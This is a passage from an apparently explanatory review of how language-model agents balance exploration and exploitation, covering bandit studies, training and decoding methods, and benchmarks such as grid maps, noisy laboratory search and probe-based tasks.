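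The whole design takes 52,500 queries per prompt, or 210,000 for four prompts, plus the queries for the equal arms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sent about 200,000 queries to GPT-3.5.

A result above the line would show that the model over-commits, but not why. To find the cause, the researchers could question the model about the histories of its failed runs and change the order of the outcomes. If it reports the records correctly, gives sensible estimates and doesn't change its answers with the order, but still wouldn't try the neglected arm with 300 rounds left, then the cause is that it explores too little.

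## What training and decoding methods change

Developers can try to make a model explore more by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights through further training, or by keeping the weights fixed and changing the decoding, the procedure that turns the model's output probabilities into a choice. Both approaches have brought small language models close to the scores of standard algorithms on bandits. It is less clear that either teaches a model to judge when exploring is worthwhile.

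### How a model learns from bandits

Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, copies an algorithm that already plays well:

1. A program draws thousands of bandit problems at random and lets UCB play them.
2. For each round, it stores the prompt that a model would have received and the arm that UCB chose, often with UCB's calculation written out as a chain of thought.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the stored text when it receives the stored prompt.

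Reinforcement learning needs no expert, because the model learns from its own play:

1. The model plays a batch of random bandits, usually writing out its reasoning before each choice.
2. For each choice, a program adds up the rewards that followed and compares the total with what it would expect at that point in a run.
3. Training makes the model's text more likely if the total was above expectation and less likely if it was below.
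4. The updated model plays a new batch, and the cycle repeats many times.

The total has to include later rewards, because trying a neglected arm usually reduces reward at first and increases it only later. This makes the signal very noisy. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the sum of the 45 rewards that follow a choice in round 5 has a standard deviation of 6.7 from noise alone, and those rewards also depend on 45 other choices. Imitation avoids this problem because every stored prompt comes with an answer.

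### Three failures in small models

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of poor play before trying to correct it through training. They mainly used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which they describe as small to medium, so their results are weak evidence about today's leading models. They drew each arm's average reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each run lasted 50 rounds.

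The most widespread failure was greediness. With ten arms and a chain of thought, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the arms on average and the two larger ones 65 per cent. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only 25 per cent. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45 per cent.

Leaving 55 per cent of the arms untried is less harmful than it sounds. The best of nine randomly chosen arms yields about 1.5 points per round, and the best of 20 about 1.9. An untried arm yields 0 on average, so a player who tried the other 11 once each would lose about 16 points. The player could then gain at most 0.4 points in each of the 30 remaining rounds, or about 12 in total. In these 20-arm games the two larger models had lower regret than UCB, which must spend its first 20 rounds trying every arm. Schmied and colleagues call this result an artefact of the short horizon, but the prompt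 included the length of the game, and a good player would take that into account.

The ten-arm games are better evidence of too little exploration. When the researchers doubled the horizon to 100 rounds, the models still stopped trying new arms after the first ten rounds or so, although exploring is worth more in a longer game. The wording of the task also affected how much the models explored. The largest model tried almost 90 per cent of the ten arms when they were described as numbered arms instead of coloured buttons.

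Frequency bias is a tendency to choose whichever arm appears most often in the history, even if its rewards are low. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues took short histories of random choices, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and recorded the probability the model gave to each arm. When another arm had a better record, the smallest model chose the most frequent arm 96 per cent of the time, and the largest 14 per cent. A model with this bias can get stuck on one arm without misjudging any reward, because each time it chooses that arm, it adds the choice to the history and becomes more likely to repeat it.

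The last failure is that the model often doesn't act on its own reasoning. The researchers told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate a value for every button and choose accordingly. They counted its reasoning as correct if its calculation ranked the right button highest, which happened in about 90 per cent of rounds (the paper gives slightly different figures in different places). In 64 per cent of those rounds, the model still made the greedy choice, the button with the highest UCB value among those it had already tried. It followed UCB in only 24 per cent of them.

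These definitions narrow the finding. Once a model has tried every button, the greedy button and UCB's button are the same, and choosing it counts as correct. All the greedy errors must therefore have occurred while at least one button was untried. UCB gives an untried button an infinite value, so in those rounds the model's reasoning could count as correct if it marked the untried buttons as infinite. In the paper's printed example, the model did this and then wrote that the green button, with a value of about 1.47, was the highest. The error appears in the written reasoning, before the model acts. Emphatic instructions to put untried buttons first made little difference.

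### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, with 30,000 updates on a pool of 512 bandits. They deducted 5 points for any answer that named no valid button. On ten arms, the smallest model's coverage fell at first, then rose to 12 percentage points above its starting level. Its frequency bias also weakened. The share of choices that went to the most frequent button fell from 70 to 35 per cent when the history contained ten or fewer repetitions, but stayed high after many repetitions.

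Training lowered the smallest model's regret. The main text reports the same result for the 9-billion-parameter model, but the appendix describes a comparison in which the untrained version did better. The researchers suggest that training made the model explore so much that it could not make up the lost reward within 50 rounds.

Adding a bonus of 1 point for the first press of each button in a run raised coverage more, from 50 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning to 70 per cent, and reduced regret further. But like the diversity bonus in the hiring game, the bonus rewards novelty directly.

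The biggest improvement came from a program that made the model try every button once before choosing freely. Models of all three sizes then played much better, which is good evidence that they could use information they would not have gathered on their own. After training to imitate 32,000 runs of UCB, the smallest model had about the same regret as UCB, whether or not the training text included the calculations.

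Reinforcement learning depended much more on written reasoning. Without a chain of thought, the trained model barely matched the untrained model with one. Doubling the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens let the smallest model match the trained 9-billion-parameter model, but used up to 25,000 tokens per run.

### Better scores from greedier play

*When Greedy Wins*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, compared imitation with three versions of reinforcement learning. The main model was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and every prompt gave the number of tries and the average reward for each arm. The versions differed in what the model earned for a choice during training:

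- The original reward is whatever the arm paid, noise included.
- The strategic reward replaces the payout with the arm's true average, rescaled so that the worst arm earns 0 and the best earns 1. If the arms average 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle one always earns 0.5.
- The algorithmic reward is 1 if the model picks the arm that UCB would pick from the same record, and 0 otherwise. Unlike imitation, it leaves the model to find its own way of reaching that choice.

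The researchers trained the model on runs of 50 rounds with five arms and tested it on 64 runs of 300 rounds. The table gives their results for bandits like those in training, with suffix failures converted from percentages to numbers of runs.

| Player | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Runs that never chose the best arm after round 50 | After round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 16 | 16 |
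| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 2 | 3 |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation | 1.05 | 81% | 4 | 4 |
| Original reward | 1.01 | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| Strategic reward | 1.01 | 81% | 3.1% of runs (2) | 4 |
| Algorithmic reward | 1.05 | 86% | 5 | 6 |

All four kinds of training brought the model up to the level of UCB and Thompson sampling, and the improvement held over runs six times as long as those in training. It also largely carried over to problems with ten arms, and from continuous rewards to rewards of 0 and 1.

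The trained models also abandoned the best arm more often. The untrained model spread its choices widely and never had a suffix failure. After training, it chose the best arm in nearly every round of some runs and almost never in others, as the greedy rule does. *When Greedy Wins* concludes that much of the gain came from more sophisticated greedy play, and that early catastrophic failures became more common.

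The evidence for extra failures is weaker than that conclusion implies. The difference between six failures in 64 runs and none is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.03), but the difference between six and UCB's three easily could be. A failure can also be minor, because the arms' averages are random and in about one bandit in nine the best arm leads the next by less than 0.1. Abandoning the best arm for the next in such a bandit loses fewer than 30 points over 300 rounds, compared with the roughly 312 that UCB earns. Reporting the regret of the failed runs would show how many were serious.

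Training can also reduce failures. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen was already greedy and failed in eight of 64 runs after round 150. The strategic reward cut this to one, while the algorithmic reward raised it to 11. But the smaller model learned much less from rewards alone. Its average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.75 with the strategic reward, compared with 1.04 with imitation.

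### How the student became greedier than its teacher

The 7-billion-parameter model trained to match UCB's choices ended up with a formula of its own, which appeared in 98 per cent of its written reasoning. Here n is the number of times the player has tried an arm, t is the current round and C is a constant:

UCB: average reward + C × √(ln t / n)

learned version: average reward + C × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

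UCB's bonus for a neglected arm grows every round, but in the learned version the bonus stays the same until the model tries the arm again. Suppose an arm has been tried once and its average is 1 point below the leader's. The UCB teacher in this study, with C = 0.5, would try it again at around round 130. Under the learned formula, with the C = 1 that the model used in a printed example, the arm's bonus stays at 0.83, which is too small for it ever to be chosen again. Neither formula would lead to another try within a 50-round training run, so training could not have corrected the difference.

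The algorithmic reward also makes greedy play an easy substitute for UCB. UCB chose the arm that was leading on its own records in 83 per cent of the first 50 rounds, so a model could collect most of the reward by always picking the leader. The researchers found that the correct formula appeared early in training, but the model often got the square roots and logarithms wrong, which seems to be why it dropped the formula.

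Training with the original and strategic rewards also favoured short-term play, because it discounted each later round by 5 per cent, so even an ideal learner might give up on the best arm, as in Rothschild's pricing problem. The prompt printed in the paper also leaves out the number of rounds remaining, so the model had no way to explore more in a 300-round game than in a 50-round one.

The model trained by imitation failed in a different way. It had trained only on rewards of 0 and 1, and when rewards were negative it made arithmetic errors and then often didn't choose the arm it had calculated to be best. In one set of bandits this happened 78 per cent of the time. Raising all the average rewards by 1, which made negative rewards rarer, reduced this to 44 per cent. All the trained models also did poorly when the arms' average rewards were closer together and the rewards were noisier.

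### How the average can improve while the worst runs get worse

Consider two players on a two-armed bandit with a gap of 0.2. The careful player tries the worse arm 60 times in every 300-round run, so its regret is always 60 × 0.2 = 12. The bold player tries the worse arm only ten times in 95 runs out of 100, for a regret of 2. In the other five runs it locks onto the worse arm after ten rounds with the better one, for a regret of 290 × 0.2 = 58. Its average regret is

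0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 58 = 4.8

The bold player's average regret is less than half the careful player's, but its worst runs have almost five times the regret of any of the careful player's runs. The bold player's median regret is 2, so the median would not show these bad runs.

The bold player's advantage also depends on the number of rounds. The table is based on the assumption that the careful player's regret grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number, as UCB's eventually does.

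| Rounds | Careful player, every run | Bold player, average | Bold player, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 | 4.8 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | 11.8 | 198 |
| 10,000 | 19.4 | 101.8 | 1,998 |

Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for greedy rules with pseudo-counts. Lock-in on a worse arm becomes exponentially rarer as the pseudo-counts grow, but for a fixed number of rounds, the setting with the lowest average regret still produces some failed runs. That setting suits a website that runs thousands of small tests and cares about total regret. A hospital that runs one trial may prefer a more cautious setting, and needs to know the failure rate as well as the average regret.

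### Changing the choice without training

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a model's choices more varied without training. But temperature acts on one token at a time, and two differently worded answers can name the same button. Gurjar and colleagues designed DORA Explorer to add variety among complete actions instead:

1. The model lists several candidate actions in a single answer.
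2. A program scores each candidate by how probable the model finds its words. The score is 0.8 times the average log-probability of the tokens minus 0.2 times its variance, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the list. The variance term penalises candidates with a few very improbable tokens, which are often malformed.
3. The program picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 all the candidates are equally likely, and at a high λ the top one nearly always wins.

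In the bandit version of DORA, λ rises from 0 to 40 over the run on a fixed schedule. On the 500-round problem, Llama-3.1 8B had suffix failures in 18 of 20 runs at temperature 0 and in none with DORA. Regret fell from 90 to 28.7, close to Thompson sampling's 25.7 but well above UCB's 17.6. On a nine-armed problem, suffix failures fell from 19 runs to one.

The schedule partly explains the lack of suffix failures. Halfway through a run, λ is only about 3. If all five buttons are on the list, even the lowest-scoring one then has at least a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, and a middling one has far more. The program therefore keeps exploring well into the second half, however the model scores the buttons after seeing the rewards. A temperature of 1.5 also eliminated suffix failures, so the regret figures are more informative, and they show a smaller advantage for DORA, at 28.7 against 34.6.

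### Do these methods work outside bandits?

In these studies, some of the methods also work when researchers apply them directly to other tasks. But none of the studies trains a model on bandits and then tests whether it explores better in another kind of task.

Schmied and colleagues retrained their smallest model on noughts and crosses, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, but only to 0.45 when the prompt didn't list the legal moves. Because the board is fully visible, the gain is better evidence that the model learned to play than that it learned to explore.

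As with bandits, ordinary reinforcement learning can raise a model's headline score while making its attempts less varied. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), FrozenLake and Sudoku, training slightly raised the success rate of the model's most probable attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed.

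*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training reward so that a model can benefit from using an early attempt to gather information. The model gets up to three attempts at the same task and writes a reflection after each failure. Each attempt gets credit for later success, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds with a reward of 1, the first gets 0.6, whereas ordinary training would give it nothing.

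With Qwen3-4B, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site, and the model's attempts stayed more varied. Jiang and colleagues also found that the method produced larger gains than ordinary training did on harder and previously unseen tasks. Sokoban hides nothing from the player, so the 11-point gain there must come from learning from failed plans. Minesweeper and the shopping site hide information, which makes them better tests of exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) likewise reports that explicitly training agents to explore improved their performance in text-based worlds involving household chores, science experiments and crafting.

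DORA also works outside bandit tasks if the model decides at each step whether to explore, instead of following the fixed schedule used for bandits. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures about cooking, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 43 per cent with this version and 6 per cent with the fixed schedule. In the main tests, this version scored 45 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the best ordinary prompt. It also discards actions the agent has already tried in the same situation, which helps the agent escape loops. Llama-3.1 8B ran into 185 loops with DORA and more than 600 with each of the other methods.

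Picking at random from the same kind of candidate list scored only 15 per cent with Qwen, so the gain did not come from variety alone. The benefits varied across games. On Jericho, a collection of long adventures written by people, at least one ordinary prompt beat DORA for each of the four models. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, DORA scored 2.8 per cent with three of the models, or one success in 36 attempts.

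## Search, testing and measurement in longer tasks

An agent that debugs software or plans laboratory experiments has to come up with its own options rather than choose from a fixed set, and what it can do next depends on what it has already found. A single action can also explore and exploit at once, as when the shortest way to a known place runs through unknown ground. Harris and Slivkins could test exploration and exploitation separately because they fixed the history in advance, but an agent in a longer task creates its own history. Researchers therefore need to score exploration from actions and results, without knowing what the agent intended.

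One solution is to give the agent no task, so that it has nothing to exploit. *Look Before You Leap* did this in text-based worlds and scored agents on the share of checkpoints they covered. Qwen3-4B covered 28.5 per cent on average, but only 18.8 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks. This drop fits the bandit finding that training for reward can narrow a model's search, but the test can't show how an agent would divide its effort if it also had a goal.

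### Wasted moves on a map

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal on a grid map where they could see a cell's contents only by stepping on it. Some cells hold tasks, most of which require the agent to complete others first. When an agent finds a task, it learns the task's prerequisites and which tasks it leads to, but not where they are. The tasks have random four-character names, so general knowledge doesn't help.

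At every step, a program works out which places are worth heading for:

- If no known task is ready to complete, the agent has to explore, and the targets are the reachable cells it has not visited.
- If the goal is ready, the goal is the only target.
- If other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells remain, the targets are those tasks.
- If other tasks are ready and unvisited cells remain, the agent may do either, and both kinds of place are targets.

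A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any target. On its own, this rule would let an agent pace back and forth between two targets forever, because every step brings it closer to one of them. The program therefore also keeps a score for the path since the agent last completed a task or entered a new cell:

stale score = closed loops + crossings of the same edge beyond two + visits to the same cell beyond two

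When there are several targets, a move that raises this score is also an error. An agent can walk into a dead end and back once without penalty, but not repeatedly. An error counts as an exploration error when the agent had to explore, as an exploitation error when it had to go to a known task, and as both when it could do either.

These definitions don't require guessing the agent's strategy, but they limit what the score can show. When both options are open, an agent can avoid errors either by always finishing known tasks first or by always looking at new cells first. A low exploration error therefore means that the agent moved efficiently, but not that it explored the right amount. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time, but in the second half of a run Gemini kept visiting new cells while Opus headed straight for the goal.

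### A correlation across 13 models

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, ranging from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They found that models with lower exploration error succeeded more often. The logarithm of exploration error explained about 95% of the variation in success rate (R² = 0.947), while exploitation error explained less than 1% (R² = 0.006).

With one point per model, the 95 per cent interval for the higher R² runs from about 0.83 to 0.98, so the relation clearly holds in this set of models. The lower R² is much less certain, because thirteen points are too few to rule out a correlation of 0.6, or an R² of 0.36.

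The strong relation is also partly built into the task. The agent is allowed three moves for every open cell. A simple search that backtracks along its own path can visit all n cells in fewer than 2n moves, so an agent that wastes few moves will usually see the whole map with moves to spare, and one that fails has usually wasted many. The models also differ in general ability, and one that loses track of its position will both wander and fail, even if it has no tendency to explore too little.

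A better test changes one thing and keeps the model the same. Park and colleagues added a summary to each prompt that listed the visited cells, the reachable cells not yet visited and the tasks ready to complete. The agent could have worked this out from its history. With the summary, GPT-4.1's successes rose from 17 to 25 out of 27, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's successes rose from 14 to 24. Exploitation errors fell too, so the experiment doesn't show which improvement contributed more to the extra successes. It does suggest that much of the wandering came from failing to keep track of information already in the history.

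Meaningful names had mixed effects, as they did on bandits. On a separate set of maps about cooking pasta, GPT-4.1 succeeded in three of 20 runs with random codes and nine of 20 with the names of ingredients and dishes (p ≈ 0.08). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in five of 20 either way, but with real names it made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors.

These maps are deterministic. A cell looks the same on every visit and a completed task stays complete, so no early result can mislead the agent. The experiment therefore provides evidence of inefficient search, but it doesn't test whether agents trust an early success too much.

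### New candidates or repeat measurements

The laboratory search that Karim and Keon built involves luck, because every measurement is noisy. Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, so there are 160,000 possibilities. Only 7 per cent are viable, and the program rejects requests to measure the rest. The agent has 15 rounds of four measurements and starts with one viable candidate whose value it knows. Each reading is the candidate's true value plus an error with a standard deviation of about 7 per cent of that value, and 15 per cent of measurements fail and return nothing. At the end the agent names one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value.

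Karim and Keon used three sets of true values. The first is artificial, and they call it the grid. Its best value is 8.76, and its starting candidate has a value of 6.87. The other two come from laboratory data on the proteins GB1 and PhoQ. Karim and Keon renamed the amino acids in these two sets so that models could not answer from memory.

A re-test is any order for a candidate that the agent has ordered before, so counting re-tests requires no knowledge of the agent's reasons. Because the program knows every true value, it can also split the final shortfall in two:

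exploration loss = best value in the whole set − best value among the candidates measured

selection loss = best value among the candidates measured − value of the final pick

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) used the same idea earlier. It calculates the most reward an agent could have earned from what it had discovered, and uses this to divide the reward the agent missed into a part due to exploration and a part due to exploitation.

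The main benchmark is the guessing rule, which re-tests its current best candidate a fixed number of times each round and uses the other measurements on untried candidates one letter away. Like the models, it must guess which of these are viable. The table gives results for the grid, with final picks on GB1 in the last column.

| Player | Re-tests | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Final pick | Final pick, GB1 |
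|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 | 6.09 |

The three models that re-tested most chose well among the few candidates they had measured, but none of those candidates was very good. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as widely as the guessing rule and then chose badly. In 78 per cent of its runs on the grid, it had measured its final pick only once. Suppose two candidates are worth 8.0 and 7.7. The worse one gives the higher reading about 36 per cent of the time if the agent measures each once, and the higher average about 23 per cent of the time if it measures each four times. An agent that compares dozens of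 single readings is likely to pick a candidate whose reading was high by luck.

On the grid, the models' mistakes did not hurt their results very much. The guessing rule achieved 53 per cent of the possible improvement over the starting candidate, and the models achieved 40 to 47 per cent. The differences were much larger on GB1, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model, did about as well as the guessing rule on both GB1 and PhoQ.

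The right number of re-tests depends on the problem. The guessing rule did best with one re-test per round on the grid, but with none on GB1 and PhoQ, because the top candidates there are far enough apart that one reading usually ranks them correctly. Karim and Keon chose these settings after seeing which worked best, which gave the rule an advantage over the models. But the settings can't explain why a model would measure only two or three candidates.

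Two other scripts did better than the guessing rule on the grid. The informed rule, which is given the viable candidates, reached 8.00. The model-guided rule, which estimates from its own readings how much each letter adds at each position, reached 7.93.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) reports narrow search on a different kind of problem. In one of its tasks, an agent looks for the highest point of a landscape by querying one location at a time. In runs where Qwen2.5-7B missed the highest point, it often settled on a lower peak early and used most of its remaining queries nearby. Simple scripts outperformed the models on every task and with every budget. The detailed analysis of behaviour covers only a small model's unsuccessful runs, so it can't show how often models search this way.

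### Why the models repeat measurements

Re-testing is sensible when readings are noisy, so Karim and Keon also ran a test without noise. They showed three of the models a history of exact readings, told them the readings were exact, and asked for the next four measurements. Every candidate was valid, so none could be rejected. Opus 4.7 still used 24 per cent of its choices on candidates it had already measured, Gemini 2.5 Flash 45 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 56 per cent. Repeating a measurement could not earn a reward or provide information. The result is stronger evidence of a mistake than the shares in the table, because it doesn't depend on any script's settings.

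The models did respond to noise. In a version with noisy readings, the shares rose to 62, 95 and 94 per cent.

Like the running summary of readings mentioned earlier, a description of how the landscape worked had little effect on the grid. Karim and Keon also gave agents a menu of ten untried candidates, each one letter away from one of the agent's three best and ranked by a simple formula fitted to the agent's readings. The menu cut re-tests by 18 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. They conclude that these models re-test because they run out of new candidates worth trying.

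A simpler explanation is that the models tend to reuse names already in the prompt. In the test with exact readings, the models repeated old four-letter strings even though any new one was valid. The menu puts untried names into the prompt, so a model with this tendency could copy those instead. The tendency would resemble the context-stickiness that Akke and colleagues found in simulated biochemical experiments. A menu of randomly chosen untried candidates would help to separate the two explanations. If it cut re-tests as much as the ranked menu did, the models had mainly lacked untried names to copy. The summary that helped agents on Park and colleagues' maps also listed unvisited places, while the summary of readings that did little here listed only candidates already tested.

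Fewer re-tests did not always improve the result. On the grid, with the menu, the best value Gemini 2.5 Flash measured rose by 0.17, but its selection loss also rose by 0.13. For DeepSeek V3.1, the increases were 0.08 and 0.10, so the added loss cancelled the gain. On GB1, where one reading is usually enough, the menu improved both models' final picks by more than three points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. Karim and Keon replayed its runs on the grid, replacing the last round with re-tests of its three leading candidates, but this recovered only about 23 per cent of its selection loss. By the last round, the model had dozens of candidates that it had measured just once, and four measurements could check only a few of them.

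They also trained a small policy from scratch with reinforcement learning on artificial landscapes only. On new landscapes of that kind, it did about as well as the guessing rule. On the language models' own grid problems, with the same noise, it beat all five models by 0.10 to 0.25 points. Only about 10 per cent of its tests were re-tests, a smaller share than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so a low share of re-tests doesn't by itself lead to a poor choice. Most of its re-tests repeated measurements that had failed. It had learned to search well but had hardly learned when to confirm a result. It was also less general than the best language model. On GB1, its final pick averaged 4.67, against 6.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol on the same runs.

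The language models played with little or no reasoning and without tools. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had reasoning switched off, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro used their lowest reasoning setting. An agent that can run code could calculate the model-guided rule's estimates itself. With a medium amount of reasoning, Opus 4.7 still re-tested 69 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 82 per cent. Both measured more candidates than they had with reasoning off, but their final picks were 0.10 to 0.26 points worse, mainly because the new candidates were poorer. Karim and Keon did not run GPT-6.1 Sol with more reasoning, so its result is weak evidence of how it would behave with more.

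### Why counting probes is a poor measure

When an agent can ask its own questions, the easiest measure to calculate is how many it asks. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful this count is. Agents handled a series of cases, such as security alerts, each described by eight numbers. For each case, the agent chose one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest, and a hidden rule determined which was best. Before each of 12 batches of cases, the agent could run up to 16 probes, which were cases it invented to see how well every action would have worked. Partway through, the rule changed without warning.

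The table shows each model's accuracy and how many different probes it made per run. Accuracy includes partial credit for nearly optimal actions and is scaled so that random choice scores 0 and perfect play scores 100.

| Model | Different probes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 12 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 13 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 38 |
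| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 113 | 53 |

Across all eight models, the number of probes predicts accuracy quite well (rank correlation 0.90), although Wang and colleagues emphasise that DeepSeek made the most probes and came only third in accuracy. Their experiments are better evidence than DeepSeek's result that making more probes doesn't cause high accuracy. When they required a minimum number of probes before every batch, the average number of probes rose from 34 to 54, but accuracy fell by 2 points on average. When they instead left past cases visible in the history, accuracy rose by 9.4 points on average.

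The number of probes an agent makes can be misleading. In a task with eight numbers to vary, an agent could make 16 probes that all change the same irrelevant number. Another could make nine, testing a starting case and then one change to each number. The first agent has the higher count, but only the second has a good chance of finding out which numbers matter. An agent that has to meet a quota of probes can easily do so with uninformative ones.

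Wang and colleagues conclude that probe quality is the likely bottleneck, but they didn't measure it directly. The visible past cases gave the models both more data and better data. A direct test would be to give each model's probes to a program that infers the rule from them as well as possible, as Guiomar and colleagues did with the test presses in their button game.

The rule change also gives some evidence on whether models hold on to early beliefs. Among the six models that had learned something before the change, accuracy fell by 27 points on average in the first batch after it. By the last two batches, each model was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier accuracy. In 36 per cent of the runs that allowed a comparison, the models described the rule the same way before and after the change. Even an ideal learner would lose some accuracy, because it would make errors at first and then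 have only a few batches to recover. Without that learner's score, it is hard to say how much of the models' remaining loss was avoidable.

Models can notice a change by repeating old probes, and those that did so more often recognised more of what had changed (rank correlation 0.86). But models that had made more probes earlier also had more to repeat. When Wang and colleagues divided the number of repeats by the number of earlier probes, the correlation fell to 0.45, which could be due to chance with only eight models.

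### Trying what is new or what is promising

An earlier experiment found a similar difference between exploring a lot and exploring well. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had four models from 2024 play *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements to discover others. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of their 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3 per cent) work.

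In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average. Llama 3.1 8B found 9, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and GPT-4o found 35, while the reasoning model o1 found 177.

To describe how players explored, Pan and colleagues scored every available element on uncertainty and empowerment. Uncertainty is high for an element that the player has rarely used, and empowerment is high for one that is likely to lead to many further discoveries. For example, "human" combines with other elements to make 83 new ones, while "alien" makes only one. The researchers used regression to estimate how strongly each score predicted the players' choices. Uncertainty predicted the choices of the models other than o1, but empowerment hardly did. People used both, and o1 relied on empowerment even more than people did. Raising the temperature made the other models try unfamiliar elements more often, but didn't make them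 favour elements with higher empowerment.

A high empowerment score requires knowing what elements are likely to make when combined, so it reflects general knowledge as well as exploration. Lists of the game's recipes are also easy to find online, and o1 may have memorized some of them. The study therefore shows that a reasoning model could do very well on a long search, but not whether it would in an unfamiliar world.

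The claim that models "think too fast" comes from looking inside Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. Pan and colleagues found the strongest signal for uncertainty in layer 2 and for empowerment in layer 72, while signals from the first layers best predicted the choice. They infer that the model decides before it has worked out which elements are promising. This is suggestive, but an early signal can predict a choice without settling it, because later layers can still change the output. When they switched off the unit most closely related to uncertainty, the model mostly stopped making valid moves, so that test couldn't show how uncertainty affected its strategy.

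### Signs of commitment inside the model

Researchers can also look for commitment itself in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions by searching for documents, and ran each question ten times. They recorded the hidden state after the fourth step of each run, then measured how similar the ten states were for each question.

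When the states were more similar, the runs tended to have more similar lengths (r = −0.35 between similarity and the variation in length). Mehta and Datta call this similarity "representational commitment". They found the same relation in two other models and on a second set of questions. From only three partial runs of a question, they could predict fairly well whether its runs would vary.

The simplest explanation is that the runs had read the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation in length much better than the hidden states did (r = −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text, the hidden states added nothing. The relation also held only for easy questions. On hard ones, where an early mistake is presumably more likely, the correlation was −0.02.

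Similarity also doesn't distinguish a sound conclusion from a bad one. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 for those where it usually gave the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten runs may converge because the agent has stopped considering alternatives or because the first document settles the question. Mehta and Datta accept that their measure detects stable behaviour but can't show that the agent settled too early.

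They also tried to cause commitment. After the third step, they added either an instruction to commit to one line of reasoning or a neutral passage of the same length. The variation in length was 28 per cent lower with the instruction than with the neutral passage. It was only 15 per cent lower than with no added text, a difference that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Accuracy was 91 per cent with the instruction, 90 per cent with the neutral passage and 92 per cent with neither. Making the agent settle sooner did not clearly reduce accuracy, but the questions included no evidence designed to make it reconsider.

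To show that an agent committed too early, an experimenter would have to give it evidence against its answer. They could copy a run at its fourth step and let both copies continue, one with an added document that clearly contradicts the agent's current answer and the other with an irrelevant document. They would also give the contradicting document to a fresh agent that had the same earlier documents but had not yet formed an answer. If the fresh agent used the document and the original agent ignored it, the original had committed too early.
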